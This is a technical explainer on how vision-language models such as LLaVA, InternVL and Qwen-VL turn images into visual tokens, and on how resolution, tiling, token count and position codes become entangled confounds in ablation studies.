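# Image resolution, tiling and token count as entangled variables in vision-language model ablations

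## How a vision-language model turns an image into tokens, and what an ablation can show

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each represented as a vector, or list of numbers), so an image also has to become a sequence of vectors. The length of that sequence, and how much of the original picture it preserves, depend on the size at which the model takes in the image, whether it first cuts the image into pieces, and how far it compresses the result. Developers rarely change one of these alone. Giving a model sharper images usually means giving it longer sequences too, so a comparison between the old model and the new one reflects both changes.

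### From pixels to visual tokens

*Building and better understanding vision-language models* (Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues, 2024) describes two common ways to connect an image to a language model. The cross-attention design inserts extra layers into the language model that draw on the image features without placing them in the text sequence. In the self-attention design, the image features join the text as additional tokens. Most recent models use the second design, which matters here because it is the only one of the two in which a larger image lengthens the language model's input sequence.

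The usual reference case is LLaVA, a family of open models that began at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft Research. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented LLaVA-1.5, which accepts only squares of 336 × 336 pixels. Suppose a user gives it a square photograph of a street, 1,344 pixels on a side, with letters 24 pixels tall on a shop sign. Software first shrinks the photograph by a factor of four in each direction, so every sixteen original pixels become one and the letters end up six pixels tall. No later part of the model can recover the information lost in this step. The information that survives is the source detail, and 336 × 336 is the encoder input size. Enlarging a tiny icon to 336 × 336 raises the encoder input size without adding source detail.

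The model then cuts the small square into patches. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced this step with the vision transformer, the type of network that most image encoders now use. For an image of height H and width W and patches P pixels on a side, the number of patches is

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}.$$

LLaVA-1.5 uses 14-pixel patches, so each side of the image holds 336 / 14 = 24 patches and the whole image holds 24 × 24 = 576. Each patch contains 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 588 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into one vector. The model adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. In the street photograph, one patch covers 56 × 56 pixels of the original, an area large enough for several letters of the sign.

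The 576 vectors pass through the image encoder. LLaVA-1.5 uses a version of CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. In every layer, each vector takes in information from the others, so a visual token represents one part of the image but also contains information from outside its patch. For example, the vector that comes out at the position of the sign also contains some information about the shopfront and the street around it.

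The connector, a small two-layer network, then converts each encoder output to the width of the language model's word vectors. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, the encoder has 303.5 million parameters, the connector 21 million and the language model 6.74 billion. The connector outputs a sequence of visual tokens. LLaVA-1.5 keeps one token per patch, for a total of 576, but many other models reduce the number of tokens around this point. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) describes a common method, which merges each block of 2 × 2 neighbouring patches so that the language model receives a quarter as many vectors. The paper accepts that merging creates an information bottleneck but justifies it because it reduces computation. In a model that merges patches, the number of patches differs from the number of visual tokens, and a study can vary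 one while holding the other fixed.

The language model receives the visual tokens and the text of the question as a single sequence and writes its answer one token at a time.

### One fixed size, tiles, or the native size

The simplest way to handle a large image is to shrink it to one fixed size, as LLaVA-1.5 does. A larger input square could make the illegible sign readable, but a pretrained encoder works best at the size it was trained on. The largest CLIP input size available to Liu and colleagues was 336 pixels. They moved LLaVA from 224 to 336 pixels by switching to a different CLIP checkpoint, which had been trained for an additional epoch at the larger size, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023).

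LLaVA's developers got past 336 pixels by tiling, which means cropping the image into pieces that the encoder processes separately at its fixed input size. Liu and colleagues tried this in an experimental variant, LLaVA-1.5-HD, and the developers made it standard in LLaVA-NeXT under the name AnyRes. The permitted grids are two tiles by two, or a single row or column of two, three or four (LLaVA, 2024). Two by two is the natural choice for the street photograph. The software resizes the photograph to 672 × 672, which leaves the letters 12 pixels tall, and cuts it into four tiles of 336 × 336. It also shrinks the whole photograph to a 336 × 336 thumbnail, which the encoder processes as a fifth image. The language model then receives up to 2,880 visual tokens instead of 576.

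The thumbnail is included because the encoder processes each tile separately. Patches exchange information only within their own tile, so only the language model can join the two halves of a sign split between tiles. Laurençon and colleagues call the thumbnail an imperfect fix because it shows the whole scene but loses the fine detail.

In native-resolution encoding, the encoder processes the whole image in one pass, without cutting it into tiles. The image stays at or near its original size and shape, so the number of patches varies from image to image. With 14-pixel patches, the street photograph would yield 96 × 96 = 9,216 patches, with the letters still at 24 pixels, if the model's limit on image size allows it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL works this way, then merges neighbouring patches to shorten the sequence.

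Laurençon and colleagues described native encoding as a promising direction in 2024. In *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report*, the Keye Team (2026) described a gradual shift towards it and listed Qwen3.5, K2.5 and MiMo among the models that had switched. The Keye Team builds a native-resolution model itself, and tiling is still in use. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) uses up to twelve tiles and a thumbnail in training, and *AMALIA-VL* (2026), a model for European Portuguese, closely follows the LLaVA-NeXT plan. Niu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Native Visual Understanding*, count four families of methods for images of varying size, including models that pair a high-resolution encoder with a low-resolution one.

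### Attention as a share of a fixed total

Many claims about what goes on inside these models concern attention, the operation by which a transformer decides how much each token draws on each of the others. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Look on Demand*, write out the standard form for a model that reads image and text in one sequence. When the model computes position i, it gives every token j a score $s_{ij}$, which measures how well the two match, and turns the scores into weights:

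$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{ik})}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over every token the model can read at that point: the image, the question and any of the answer it has already written. Dividing by this sum makes the weights, which are all positive, add up to one, so if one token receives more attention, the rest together receive less. If the existing scores stay the same, adding tokens reduces the share of attention each existing token receives.

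Suppose a question has 100 text tokens and every token, visual or textual, gets the same attention score. With 144 visual tokens, the image as a whole receives 144/244 of the attention, or 59%. With 576, it receives 576/676, or 85%, while the weight on each visual token falls from 0.41% to 0.15%. A study could therefore report that attention to the image rose steeply or that it fell by almost two thirds, depending on the measure, even though all tokens scored equally in both conditions. These token counts are realistic, since *CARES* (2025) gives 144 and 576 as the approximate numbers of visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL for images of 336 × 336 and 672 × 672. Real scores are unequal, and a trained model may learn to offset the change in token count, though how far it does so has to be measured.

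For every token, the language model computes one such set of weights in each attention head of each layer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 layers of 28 heads, so it computes 784 sets per token. A statement such as "the model attends to the image mainly in its early layers" summarises thousands of these sets across many heads and images. The image encoder has its own, separate attention. Its weights sum to one over the patches of the encoder's current input, which for a tiling model is one tile.

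### Ablations and confounds

An ablation is a comparison in which researchers change one design choice, keep everything else the same and measure the difference. The term originally meant removing a component to see what the system loses without it, but in work on vision-language models it also covers swapping one component for another or raising or lowering a setting. A confound is a second variable that changes together with the one under study and could explain the result. When a confound is present, the favoured explanation may still be correct, but the comparison alone is not enough to distinguish it from the other explanation.

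Even a simple ablation can change two variables at once. Liu and colleagues tested the value of the thumbnail by training a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5-HD with and without it. With the thumbnail, the score rose from 62.9 to 63.8 on GQA, a set of short-answer questions about photographs, and from 31.9 to 35.1 on MM-Vet, which tests open-ended conversation about images. They attribute the gains to the global context the thumbnail supplies, which is the most likely explanation. But the thumbnail was a 224 × 224 image, which at 14 pixels per patch adds as many as 256 visual tokens. Some of the gain might have come from having more image tokens, whatever part of the image they represented. A third condition that used the same number of tokens for something other than an overview, such as a second copy of one tile, would have separated the two effects.

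Comparisons between successive releases are much less controlled. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 61.3 and LLaVA-NeXT-13B scored 67.1. The difference can't be attributed solely to AnyRes and its fourfold increase in pixels, because the release post also describes a new mixture of training data. The developers added several sets of documents, charts and diagrams and dropped TextCaps, a caption set that shares its training images with TextVQA. The added practice at reading text would help on TextVQA, while the loss of familiar images would hurt. The developers published these scores in a product announcement and never claimed to have isolated the effect of resolution, so readers who cite them as evidence for higher resolution are making that claim themselves.

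Some teams notice the second variable and control for it. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) compares tiling with native-resolution encoding and reports that the native version did as well or better on several benchmarks. The team then noticed that their tiling procedure sometimes enlarged small images considerably to fit them to a grid, so the two versions differed in image size as well as in whether the image was cut. To control for this, the team also tested a version that resized each image exactly as the tiling procedure would have but left it whole. A gap remained on the English part of OCRBench-V2, a text-reading benchmark, and the enlargement of small images could not explain it.

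Claims about a model's internals face the same difficulty with more variables in play. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, studied how several models count objects, using simple synthetic pictures such as black dots on a white ground. In LLaVA-1.5-7B the heads that put the most attention on the image sit in the first layer. In the Qwen models the heads that matter for counting cluster in the middle layers, and those are also the ones that attend most to the image. Call LLaVA-1.5 model A and Qwen2.5-VL model B. Model B takes larger images than model A and attends to them differently, and at least four variables could be responsible:

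- **Source detail.** Model B can take in a large picture without shrinking it to 336 × 336, so the dots may reach its encoder sharper.
- **Number of visual tokens.** Model A always produces 576. Model B's number varies with the picture, and for a picture of 336 × 336 it is 144, fewer than model A's.
- **Position codes.** Model A's encoder has learned position vectors for one fixed grid, whereas model B uses a rotary scheme that accommodates grids of any shape.
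- **Sequence length.** The language model reads the visual tokens and the text together, so the total over which attention divides differs between the models, as does the distance from the question back to the start of the image.

The models also have different encoders, language models and training data. Che and colleagues suggest in one place that training left LLaVA-1.5's counting circuitry underdeveloped, and in another that Qwen's architecture allows more efficient circuits late in the network. Either may be true, but we can't tell which from this comparison. Their main results are better supported because they come from a single model. They fed Qwen2.5-VL pairs of pictures that differed in the number of dots but otherwise had the same layout, which held all four variables constant.

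That kind of control is hard to achieve when comparing different models. Niu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field had no systematic framework for ablating strategies for large images, and the vision transformer itself is part of the reason. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a larger image with the same patch size makes a longer sequence, and that the pretrained position embeddings may then lose their meaning. With the patch size fixed, doubling the height and width of the input quadruples the number of patches, even if the experimenter only meant to change the resolution.

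## How input size, tiles and patches set the number of visual tokens

Doubling an image's height and width may quadruple the number of visual tokens, raise it a little or leave it unchanged, depending on whether the model merges patches, whether it cuts the image into tiles and what upper limits its developers set. These rules are fixed, so anyone who knows a model's settings can calculate an image's token count without running the model.

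### One image in one pass

The simplest case is native-resolution encoding, where the number of patches is HW/P², as before, and the model may merge each block of m × m patches into one visual token. The merge factor m equals 1 in a model that keeps every patch. Each token covers a square Pm pixels on a side, so the number of visual tokens is

$$V = \frac{HW}{(Pm)^2}.$$

Qwen2.5-VL has 14-pixel patches and a merge factor of 2, so one token covers 28 × 28 pixels. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

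$$\ln V = \ln(HW) - 2\ln(Pm).$$

Within a single model, P and m are fixed, so the last term is constant. The logarithm of the token count therefore rises by exactly as much as the logarithm of the pixel count, which makes the two logarithms perfectly collinear.

Suppose a researcher runs one model on the same questions at ten image sizes and wants to know whether the extra pixels or the extra tokens raised its score. The obvious method is a regression with both variables:

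$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln(HW) + \beta_2 \ln V + \text{error}.$$

Substituting the previous equation for ln V gives

$$\text{score} = \big[\beta_0 - 2\beta_2\ln(Pm)\big] + (\beta_1 + \beta_2)\ln(HW) + \text{error}.$$

The data determine only the sum of β₁ and β₂. If the sum is 3, the pixels may contribute all of it, the tokens may contribute all of it, or the pixels may contribute 5 while the tokens subtract 2. All three possibilities predict the same scores at every size, so testing more sizes wouldn't help. Real software rounds image sides to whole patches, which slightly loosens the relation between pixels and tokens, but regression estimates that relied on these rounding differences would be very unstable.

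Pooling models with different patch sizes or merge factors breaks the collinearity, but Pm then varies too. The same equation ties the three variables together, so fixing any two fixes the third. If a researcher raises the pixel count and holds the token count steady, each token covers more pixels. No experiment on a single-pass model can change the number of pixels while keeping both the number of tokens and the area per token the same.

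HW is the number of pixels that reach the encoder, regardless of how much detail they carry. Shrinking a photograph to half its size and enlarging it back to its original size removes source detail without changing H, W or V. Source detail is therefore easier to vary on its own than the other quantities.

### Tiles and the token threshold

A tiling model repeats the single-pass calculation for each tile and adds the results. For AnyRes, with a grid of a × b tiles, one thumbnail and T tokens per view, a later post by LLaVA's developers gives the total as

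$$L = (a \times b + 1) \times T.$$

For LLaVA-NeXT's largest grid that is 5 × 576 = 2,880. The developers wanted larger grids for documents, because the software shrinks any image that exceeds the largest grid. In their experiments they used SO400M, a Google encoder that takes squares of 384 × 384 pixels and produces 729 tokens for each. A grid of six by six would then give 37 × 729 = 26,973 tokens. To avoid sequences of that length, they set a threshold τ and shrink the output of every view when the total exceeds it:

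$$T_{\text{new}} = \min\left(T,\ \frac{\tau}{ab+1}\right).$$

With the threshold τ at 7,290, a full six-by-six grid leaves about 197 tokens per view. Interpolation reduces the token count after encoding, so the encoder still processes every tile at full size. Each remaining token covers a square about 27 pixels wide instead of 14. Adding tiles therefore lengthens the sequence only until it reaches the threshold. After that, more tiles spread the same number of tokens over more pixels, which partly separates resolution from token count.

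Raising the token cap lengthened training more than raising the maximum grid size did, at least with the small language model the developers used (0.5 billion parameters). With a cap of 3,645 tokens, raising the largest grid from two by two to six by six lengthened training from six and a half hours to just over eight. Keeping the six-by-six grid and raising the cap to 12,393 tokens lengthened it to more than thirteen. Both settings are maxima, and a training image of modest size never fills a large grid. When the developers enlarged smaller images so that every image measured at least 2,304 pixels on its long side, with a cap of 7,290 tokens, training time rose from about eleven hours to more than twenty-one. Enlarging the images added no source detail, and the developers found no improvement in performance.

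### One photograph through five models

The calculations below use a photograph 1,344 pixels wide and 896 high, containing an object 112 pixels wide. Both sides of the photograph are multiples of 448, 32 and 28, so most of the calculations need no rounding.

LLaVA-1.5 produces 576 tokens for every image. If the software pads the photograph to a square and then shrinks it, it reaches the encoder at a quarter of its original scale and fills 24 × 16 = 384 of the 576 patches. The remaining third of the tokens come from blank padding.

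LLaVA-NeXT first chooses a grid. LLaVA-derived code on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, tries each permitted canvas (the area a grid of tiles covers) and finds the largest scale at which the whole photograph fits. It picks the canvas that preserves the most pixels, never counting more than the original had, and breaks ties in favour of the least empty space. On a two-by-two canvas of 672 × 672, the photograph fits at half scale, or 672 × 448, which preserves 301,056 pixels. A single row of tiles preserves 169,344 and a single column 75,264, so the code picks the two-by-two canvas.

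A second copy of LLaVA's code on Hugging Face computes the grid shape by dividing the canvas dimensions by `patch_size`. In this function, `patch_size` is the side length of a tile, 336 pixels, so the grid is 2 × 2. A reader who took it for the 14-pixel patch would get 48 × 48, the grid of patches across the whole canvas.

Four tiles and a thumbnail give a nominal 2,880 tokens, but LLaVA-NeXT discards the tokens that came from padding. The photograph fills only 32 of the canvas's 48 rows of patches, which leaves 32 × 48 = 1,536 tokens. The model adds a learned marker to the end of each of the 32 rows, and the thumbnail contributes 576 tokens, for a total of 2,144.

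InternVL, a family of open models from Shanghai AI Laboratory, picks the grid whose ratio of columns to rows is closest to the image's own proportions (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models*). It then resizes the image to fill that grid exactly, which avoids padding but may stretch the picture a little. Each tile is 448 pixels on a side and yields 1,024 patches. The model reduces these to 256 tokens by pixel unshuffle, which stacks the vectors of four neighbouring patches into one longer vector.

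The photograph's proportions are exactly three to two, matching a grid of three by two tiles. That grid measures 1,344 × 896, the same as the photograph, so the software doesn't need to resize it. Six tiles and a thumbnail give 7 × 256 = 1,792 tokens. The preprocessing code that InternVL released for version 3 produces the same grid. It also squashes the photograph into a square thumbnail with a third of the original width and half the height.

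A six-by-four grid has the same proportions, but its 24 tiles exceed the released code's default limit of 12. The model card from InternVL (2025) allows 36, but even then the code chooses the smaller grid. When two grids match the image's proportions equally well, the code accepts the larger one only if its area is less than twice the original image's, and a six-by-four grid would have four times the image's area.

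Qwen2.5-VL uses an image processor written for its predecessor, Qwen2-VL, and an adapted copy is available on Hugging Face. The processor rounds each side to the nearest multiple of 28 and shrinks the image if it exceeds a maximum number of pixels, a setting that papers rarely report. Without shrinking, the photograph gives 48 × 32 = 1,536 tokens. The processor's default maximum is 1,003,520 pixels, and the photograph has 1,204,224, so it would be reduced to 1,204 × 812 pixels, giving 43 × 29 = 1,247 tokens. A copy of the Qwen2.5-VL settings on Hugging Face raises the maximum to 12,845,056 pixels, so the photograph would keep its original size. Two research groups could therefore run the same model on the same picture with token counts that differ by almost a fifth.

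In the next generation, Qwen3-VL, the patch grows to 16 pixels and the merge factor stays at 2, according to Hugging Face's *Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct / preprocessor_config.json*. Each token therefore covers 32 × 32 pixels, and the photograph gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 tokens. Despite its name, the file's `longest_edge` value of 16,777,216 is a limit on the total number of pixels; the older settings file gives the same value for `longest_edge` and for the maximum pixel count. The Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL limits both equal 16,384 tokens, so Qwen3-VL can take in about 31% more pixels than Qwen2.5-VL within the same maximum sequence length.

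| Model | Scale at which the encoder receives the photograph | Patches encoded | Visual tokens | Width of the 112-pixel object, in patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (padded) | 1/4 | 576 | 576 | 2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 1/2 | 2,880 | 2,144 | 4 |
| InternVL3 | 1 | 7,168 | 1,792 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1 | 6,144 | 1,536 | 8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 1 | 4,704 | 1,176 | 7 |

The patch counts for LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3 include the thumbnail. The object widths refer to the tiles.

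LLaVA-NeXT sends its language model the most tokens of the five but has the second-lowest source detail. Its grid of tile tokens is the same size as Qwen2.5-VL's, 48 across and 32 down, and in both models each of these tokens covers a 28 × 28 square of the original photograph. Qwen2.5-VL computes the token from all 784 pixels in that square, while LLaVA-NeXT shrinks the image first and computes it from the 196 pixels left, so equal token counts and coverage don't guarantee equal information.

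InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL make a closer pair. They receive the same pixels at the same scale, cut them into 14-pixel patches and merge each two-by-two block of patches into one token. InternVL3's tile borders fall at multiples of 448 pixels, which are also multiples of 28, so the merged blocks line up in both models. InternVL3 adds 256 thumbnail tokens, confines each patch's attention in the encoder to its own tile and uses different position codes. The released models also differ in their encoders, language models and training data. But a team that trained the same model once with each input scheme would hold resolution and patch size constant, and would need to account only for the thumbnail, the tile borders and the position codes.

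The two schemes also distribute computation differently. In an encoder layer where every patch attends to every other, the 6,144 patches of the undivided photograph form about 37.7 million pairs. InternVL3's seven views contain more patches but form only 7.3 million pairs in total. In the language model, InternVL3 has more pairs because its sequence is longer.

### How the count grows with image size

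A single photograph can't show how the schemes diverge as images get larger. *CARES*, a method for choosing the input size that suits each question, includes approximate formulas for a square image with sides of s pixels. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to the next whole number:

$$V_{\text{Qwen2.5-VL}} = \lceil s/28\rceil^2$$

$$V_{\text{AnyRes}} = 576\,\big(1+\min\{\lceil s/336\rceil^2,\,4\}\big)$$

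$$V_{\text{InternVL3}} = 256\,\big(n + \mathbf{1}[n>1]\big),\qquad n=\min\{\lceil s/448\rceil^2,\,40\}$$

In the last line n is the number of tiles, and the term in square brackets adds one thumbnail when there is more than one tile. The formulas give these counts:

| Side of the square, in pixels | AnyRes | InternVL3 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 336 | 1,152 | 256 | 144 |
| 672 | 2,880 | 1,280 | 576 |
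| 1,024 | 2,880 | 2,560 | 1,369 |
| 2,048 | 2,880 | 6,656 | 5,476 |
| 4,096 | 2,880 | 10,496 | 21,609 |

Qwen2.5-VL's visual token count grows with the square of the image's side length. AnyRes reaches its maximum early and stays there, while InternVL3's count rises in steps as its tile grid gains rows and columns. At 336 pixels per side, the AnyRes model receives eight times as many visual tokens as Qwen2.5-VL, but at 4,096 pixels it receives less than a seventh as many. A comparison of the two "at the same resolution" could therefore give either one a large advantage in sequence length, depending on the resolution chosen.

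Researchers cannot use the flat part of the AnyRes curve to study resolution with the token count fixed. The software shrinks every larger image to the same canvas, so the encoder receives no more pixels from a 4,096-pixel photograph than from a 672-pixel one.

Because InternVL's token count rises in steps, source detail can vary while the token count stays fixed. The released code moves a square image up to a larger grid once the image's area exceeds half that of the new canvas. This happens at 634 pixels per side for a two-by-two grid and 951 for three-by-three, whereas the *CARES* formula puts these steps at 449 and 897. Squares of 640 and 890 pixels are both resized to 896 × 896, and each gives 1,280 tokens. If they are copies of the same picture, every object also covers the same number of patches in both, but the larger copy has more source detail.

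The formulas are less reliable for very large images because the released software has limits that the formulas omit or set differently. With InternVL's default limit of 12 tiles, a square image gets at most a three-by-three grid, so its count stops at 2,560. If the limit is 36 or 40, the code gives squares of 2,048 and 4,096 pixels the same six-by-six grid and 9,472 tokens. Forty tiles can't form a square grid, so the *CARES* maximum of 10,496 requires a grid the code wouldn't choose for a square image. For Qwen2.5-VL, the settings on Hugging Face cap the count at 16,384, well below 21,609. *ERASE* (Lee, Min and Kim, 2026) gives a figure of around 16,000 tokens for a 4K image.

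Published maximum token counts also differ in what they include. *PACT* (Dhouib, Vanier and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 10,240 tokens from 40 tiles for InternVL2, which is the *CARES* figure without the thumbnail. A study that relies on token counts should log them from the model as it runs, along with the size limits and the tile cap, rather than copy them from another paper.

### What each change moves

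The number of visual tokens determines most of the compute and memory the language model needs, while the encoder's needs depend on the number of patches and how many it processes together. A model that merges patches can therefore have a short visual token sequence but an encoder that needs a lot of compute and memory. Lee and colleagues found that storing the full attention map of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's image encoder for high-resolution input takes more than 120 gigabytes. Three of the token-reduction methods they compared need such maps and ran out of memory on the Qwen models, but all three ran on InternVL3, whose encoder processes one tile at a time.

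The table lists common design changes and the variables each one affects. The other settings stay the same in every row, and the original image is large and sharp in every row except the last. "Attention span" means how much of the picture a patch can attend to inside the encoder.

| Change | Source detail | Object size in patches | Visual tokens | Encoder attention span | Duplicated content | Compute |
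|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger input, encoded in one pass | Rises up to the original size | Rises | Rise in proportion to pixels | Whole picture, more patches | None | Rises in encoder and language model |
| More tiles, below the token threshold | Rises | Rises | Rise with each tile | Smaller part of the picture | Thumbnail, as before | Rises in encoder and language model |
| More tiles, above the token threshold | Rises | Rises | Fixed | Smaller part of the picture | Thumbnail, as before | Rises mainly in the encoder |
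| Thumbnail added | Same | Same in tiles, with a second, smaller copy | Rise by one view | Whole picture, in the thumbnail only | Whole picture appears twice | Rises by one view |
| Same pixels cut into tiles, no thumbnail | Same | Same, but borders may split objects | Same | Falls from whole picture to one tile | None | Encoder attention falls |
| Smaller patches | Same | Rises | Rise | Same area, more patches | None | Rises in encoder and language model |
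| Larger merge factor | Same | Same | Fall | Same | None | Falls in the language model |
| Small image enlarged before encoding in one pass | Same | Rises | Rise | Whole picture, more patches | None | Rises in encoder and language model |

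## How position codes and sequence length change with resolution

Most of these design changes also alter the position codes, the numbers or vectors that record where each token belongs. Attention by itself ignores order, so without position codes, shuffling an image's patches would not change the encoder's output for each patch. A vision-language model supplies position information in both the image encoder and the language model, and a larger image changes the two in different ways.

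### Positions inside the image encoder

LLaVA-1.5's encoder has a learned table with one position vector for each cell of its 24 × 24 grid. A 672 × 672 image encoded in one pass would have 48 × 48 = 2,304 patches, four times as many as the table covers. The usual remedy is to interpolate the table, enlarging it to 48 × 48 as if it were a small picture, so that each new position vector is a weighted average of the nearest trained ones.

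After interpolation, a patch halfway across the image still gets the vector for "halfway across", but neighbouring patches get vectors about half as far apart as in training. In *MM1.5*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues at Apple (2024) used this method to adapt an encoder built for 378 × 378 images to 672 × 672, then trained it further. When they compare the two input sizes, the larger one has both finer detail and different position vectors.

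The encoders of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL use rotary codes, which need no table. In each attention head, the model splits a token's vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. At position m, pair i turns through the angle mθᵢ, where

$$\theta_i = b^{-2i/d}.$$

Here d is the vector's length and b is the base, a constant. The first pairs rotate quickly from one position to the next, and the last pairs rotate very slowly. When the model compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles affects the result, so the attention score depends on how far apart the tokens are. In the two-dimensional version, some pairs rotate with the patch's row number and the rest with its column number. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) explains that the encoder can process images of varying size because the rule gives a code for any row and column.

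Rotary codes still change with resolution. Adjacent patches stay one step apart, but a larger image has more steps between its opposite edges, possibly more than the encoder was trained on. Interpolation instead keeps the overall range and shrinks the steps.

Tiling avoids both changes because every tile has the size the encoder was trained on, but every tile also reuses the same positions. With four tiles and a thumbnail, LLaVA-NeXT uses each position vector five times. In the street photograph, two patches 672 original pixels apart have identical codes if they occupy the same cell of neighbouring tiles. Patches that touch across a tile border get codes from opposite edges of the table. If two tiles of a scanned page are blank, the encoder produces identical vectors for them, and only the language model's own position codes can distinguish them.

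### From a grid to a single line

Most language models number their tokens 0, 1, 2 and so on, so a vision-language model built on one usually flattens the image's patch grid row by row. In LLaVA-1.5, the patch to the right is one position away and the patch below is 24 away. In a full LLaVA-NeXT canvas, the patch below is 49 positions away because each row has 48 patches and a row-end token. Higher resolution therefore increases vertical distances in the sequence but not horizontal ones.

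LLaVA gained the row-end token when it moved from one fixed size to variable sizes. A sequence of 1,536 visual tokens could come from a grid 48 wide and 32 high, or from one 32 wide and 48 high, and the row-end tokens show where each row stops. Other models arrange the tokens tile by tile and put separators or labels between tiles.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such labels help. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with four tiles and an overview image (their name for the thumbnail), at 144 visual tokens each. Every version had 720 visual tokens and the same source detail. The first had no labels. The second used separators: a colon for the overview, a comma between columns and a line-break token between rows. The third, called "index", gave each tile's image number, row and column as text. The fourth had no labels but placed the overview after the tiles instead of before them.

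| Tile label | Overview | Average | Referring and grounding | General | Knowledge | Text-rich | InfoVQA | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Before | 62.5 | 74.0 | 64.1 | 53.5 | 58.6 | 48.3 | 73.2 |
| Separators | Before | 62.5 | 74.5 | 63.8 | 53.0 | 58.8 | 49.7 | 74.3 |
| Index | Before | 62.4 | 74.8 | 63.4 | 52.7 | 58.6 | 48.6 | 73.4 |
| None | After | 62.8 | 73.8 | 64.1 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.7 | 73.3 |

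Zhang and colleagues conclude that tile labels aren't strictly necessary. Separators helped a little on DocVQA and InfoVQA, which test questions about documents and infographics, and the index helped a little on referring and grounding tasks, in which the model interprets or produces image coordinates. Even these small gains could be noise, because the paper's tables list the unlabelled model's knowledge score as 53.3, 53.5 and 53.7 for what appear to be the same settings. With only four tiles, the model may also be able to infer nearly everything a label would provide from the order of the tiles. The final MM1.5 models allow up to nine tiles, and for them the team chose the index with the overview last, a combination they didn't test in this experiment.

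### How far the question sits from the image

Suppose the image comes first and a 100-token question directly follows it. With 576 visual tokens, the first and last question tokens are 576 and 675 positions from the first image token. With 2,880 visual tokens, those distances are 2,880 and 2,979, and row-end tokens would add at most 48 to each. The last image token is next to the question in both cases.

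The thumbnail, a small copy of the whole picture, moves the most. In LLaVA-1.5, it is the entire image input, and its 576 tokens lie 1 to 576 positions before the question. LLaVA-NeXT puts the thumbnail before the tiles, so those tokens lie 2,305 to 2,880 positions before the question.

Li and Zhang (2025), in *ID-Align*, write out what rotary codes do with such distances. If Δ is the distance between two tokens, the average attention score has the form

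$$s(\Delta) = \sum_{i=0}^{d/2-1}\big[A_i\cos(\Delta\theta_i) + B_i\sin(\Delta\theta_i)\big],$$

where Aᵢ and Bᵢ depend on the average content of the two vectors. Each term rises and falls as Δ grows. At distance zero every cosine equals one, and if most of the Aᵢ are positive, the score starts high and falls as the terms drift out of step.

The base sets how quickly this happens. Vicuna-7B, a language model used in the LLaVA line, has 128-dimensional heads and a base of 10,000. The middle pair of dimensions in each head (i = 32) makes about 0.9 turns over 576 positions and 4.6 turns over 2,880. With a base of ten million, the figure Li and Zhang give for the Qwen models, the same pair turns only 10 degrees over 576 positions and 52 degrees over 2,880.

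Researchers dispute whether distance weakens attention. The original paper on rotary codes proved that an upper limit on the attention score falls with distance, but the score itself can lie well below that limit. Other researchers showed that if the vectors are random with an average of zero, the expected score is zero at every distance. Li and Zhang replied that with other averages the score can fall or rise. They took 100 passages from Wikipedia, picked ten pairs of vectors from each layer of Vicuna-7B and recomputed their scores at growing distances. The scores fell on average, which supports decay in that model, but these vectors came from text, and image vectors may behave differently.

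Their remedy, ID-Align, gives each tile token the position number of the thumbnail token that covers the same area. Token count and source detail stay the same, but the image's position range shrinks from 2,880 to 576. With Vicuna and a CLIP encoder, the average over nine benchmarks rose from 64.57 to 65.39. The biggest gain was on questions about relations between things, from 60.87 to 66.96, while logical reasoning dropped from 36.44 to 34.75. With Qwen2.5 and a different encoder, the average rose only from 71.72 to 72.03. Li and Zhang attribute the smaller gain to Qwen's larger base. This fits the arithmetic, but the encoder and the rest of the language model also changed. ID-Align both brings the image closer to the question and matches each tile token to its counterpart in the thumbnail. *CoMemo* (2025) proposes a similar scheme for both reasons.

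The overview experiment in MM1.5 has a related confound. Placing the overview last raised the average score from 62.5 to 62.8. Zhang and colleagues say this is because a language model's tokens can attend only to earlier ones, so an overview placed last can draw on all the tiles. But the move also brought the overview 576 positions closer to the question.

### Height and width as separate axes

Qwen2-VL introduced multi-axis rotary codes, which give each token three position numbers, for time, height and width. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) explains that a text token uses the same number on all three axes, while the visual tokens of a still image share one time value and take their height and width values from their place in the patch grid. Vertically adjacent patches are therefore one step apart, whatever the width of the image.

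In the Qwen scheme, the text after an image starts just above the highest position number the image used, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). If an image of 24 × 24 tokens opens the sequence, it uses numbers 0 to 23 and the text begins at 24. With a 48 × 48 image, the text begins at 48. Doubling the height and width therefore quadruples the token count but only doubles the distance from the start of the image to the text, whereas in a flattened sequence that distance also quadruples.

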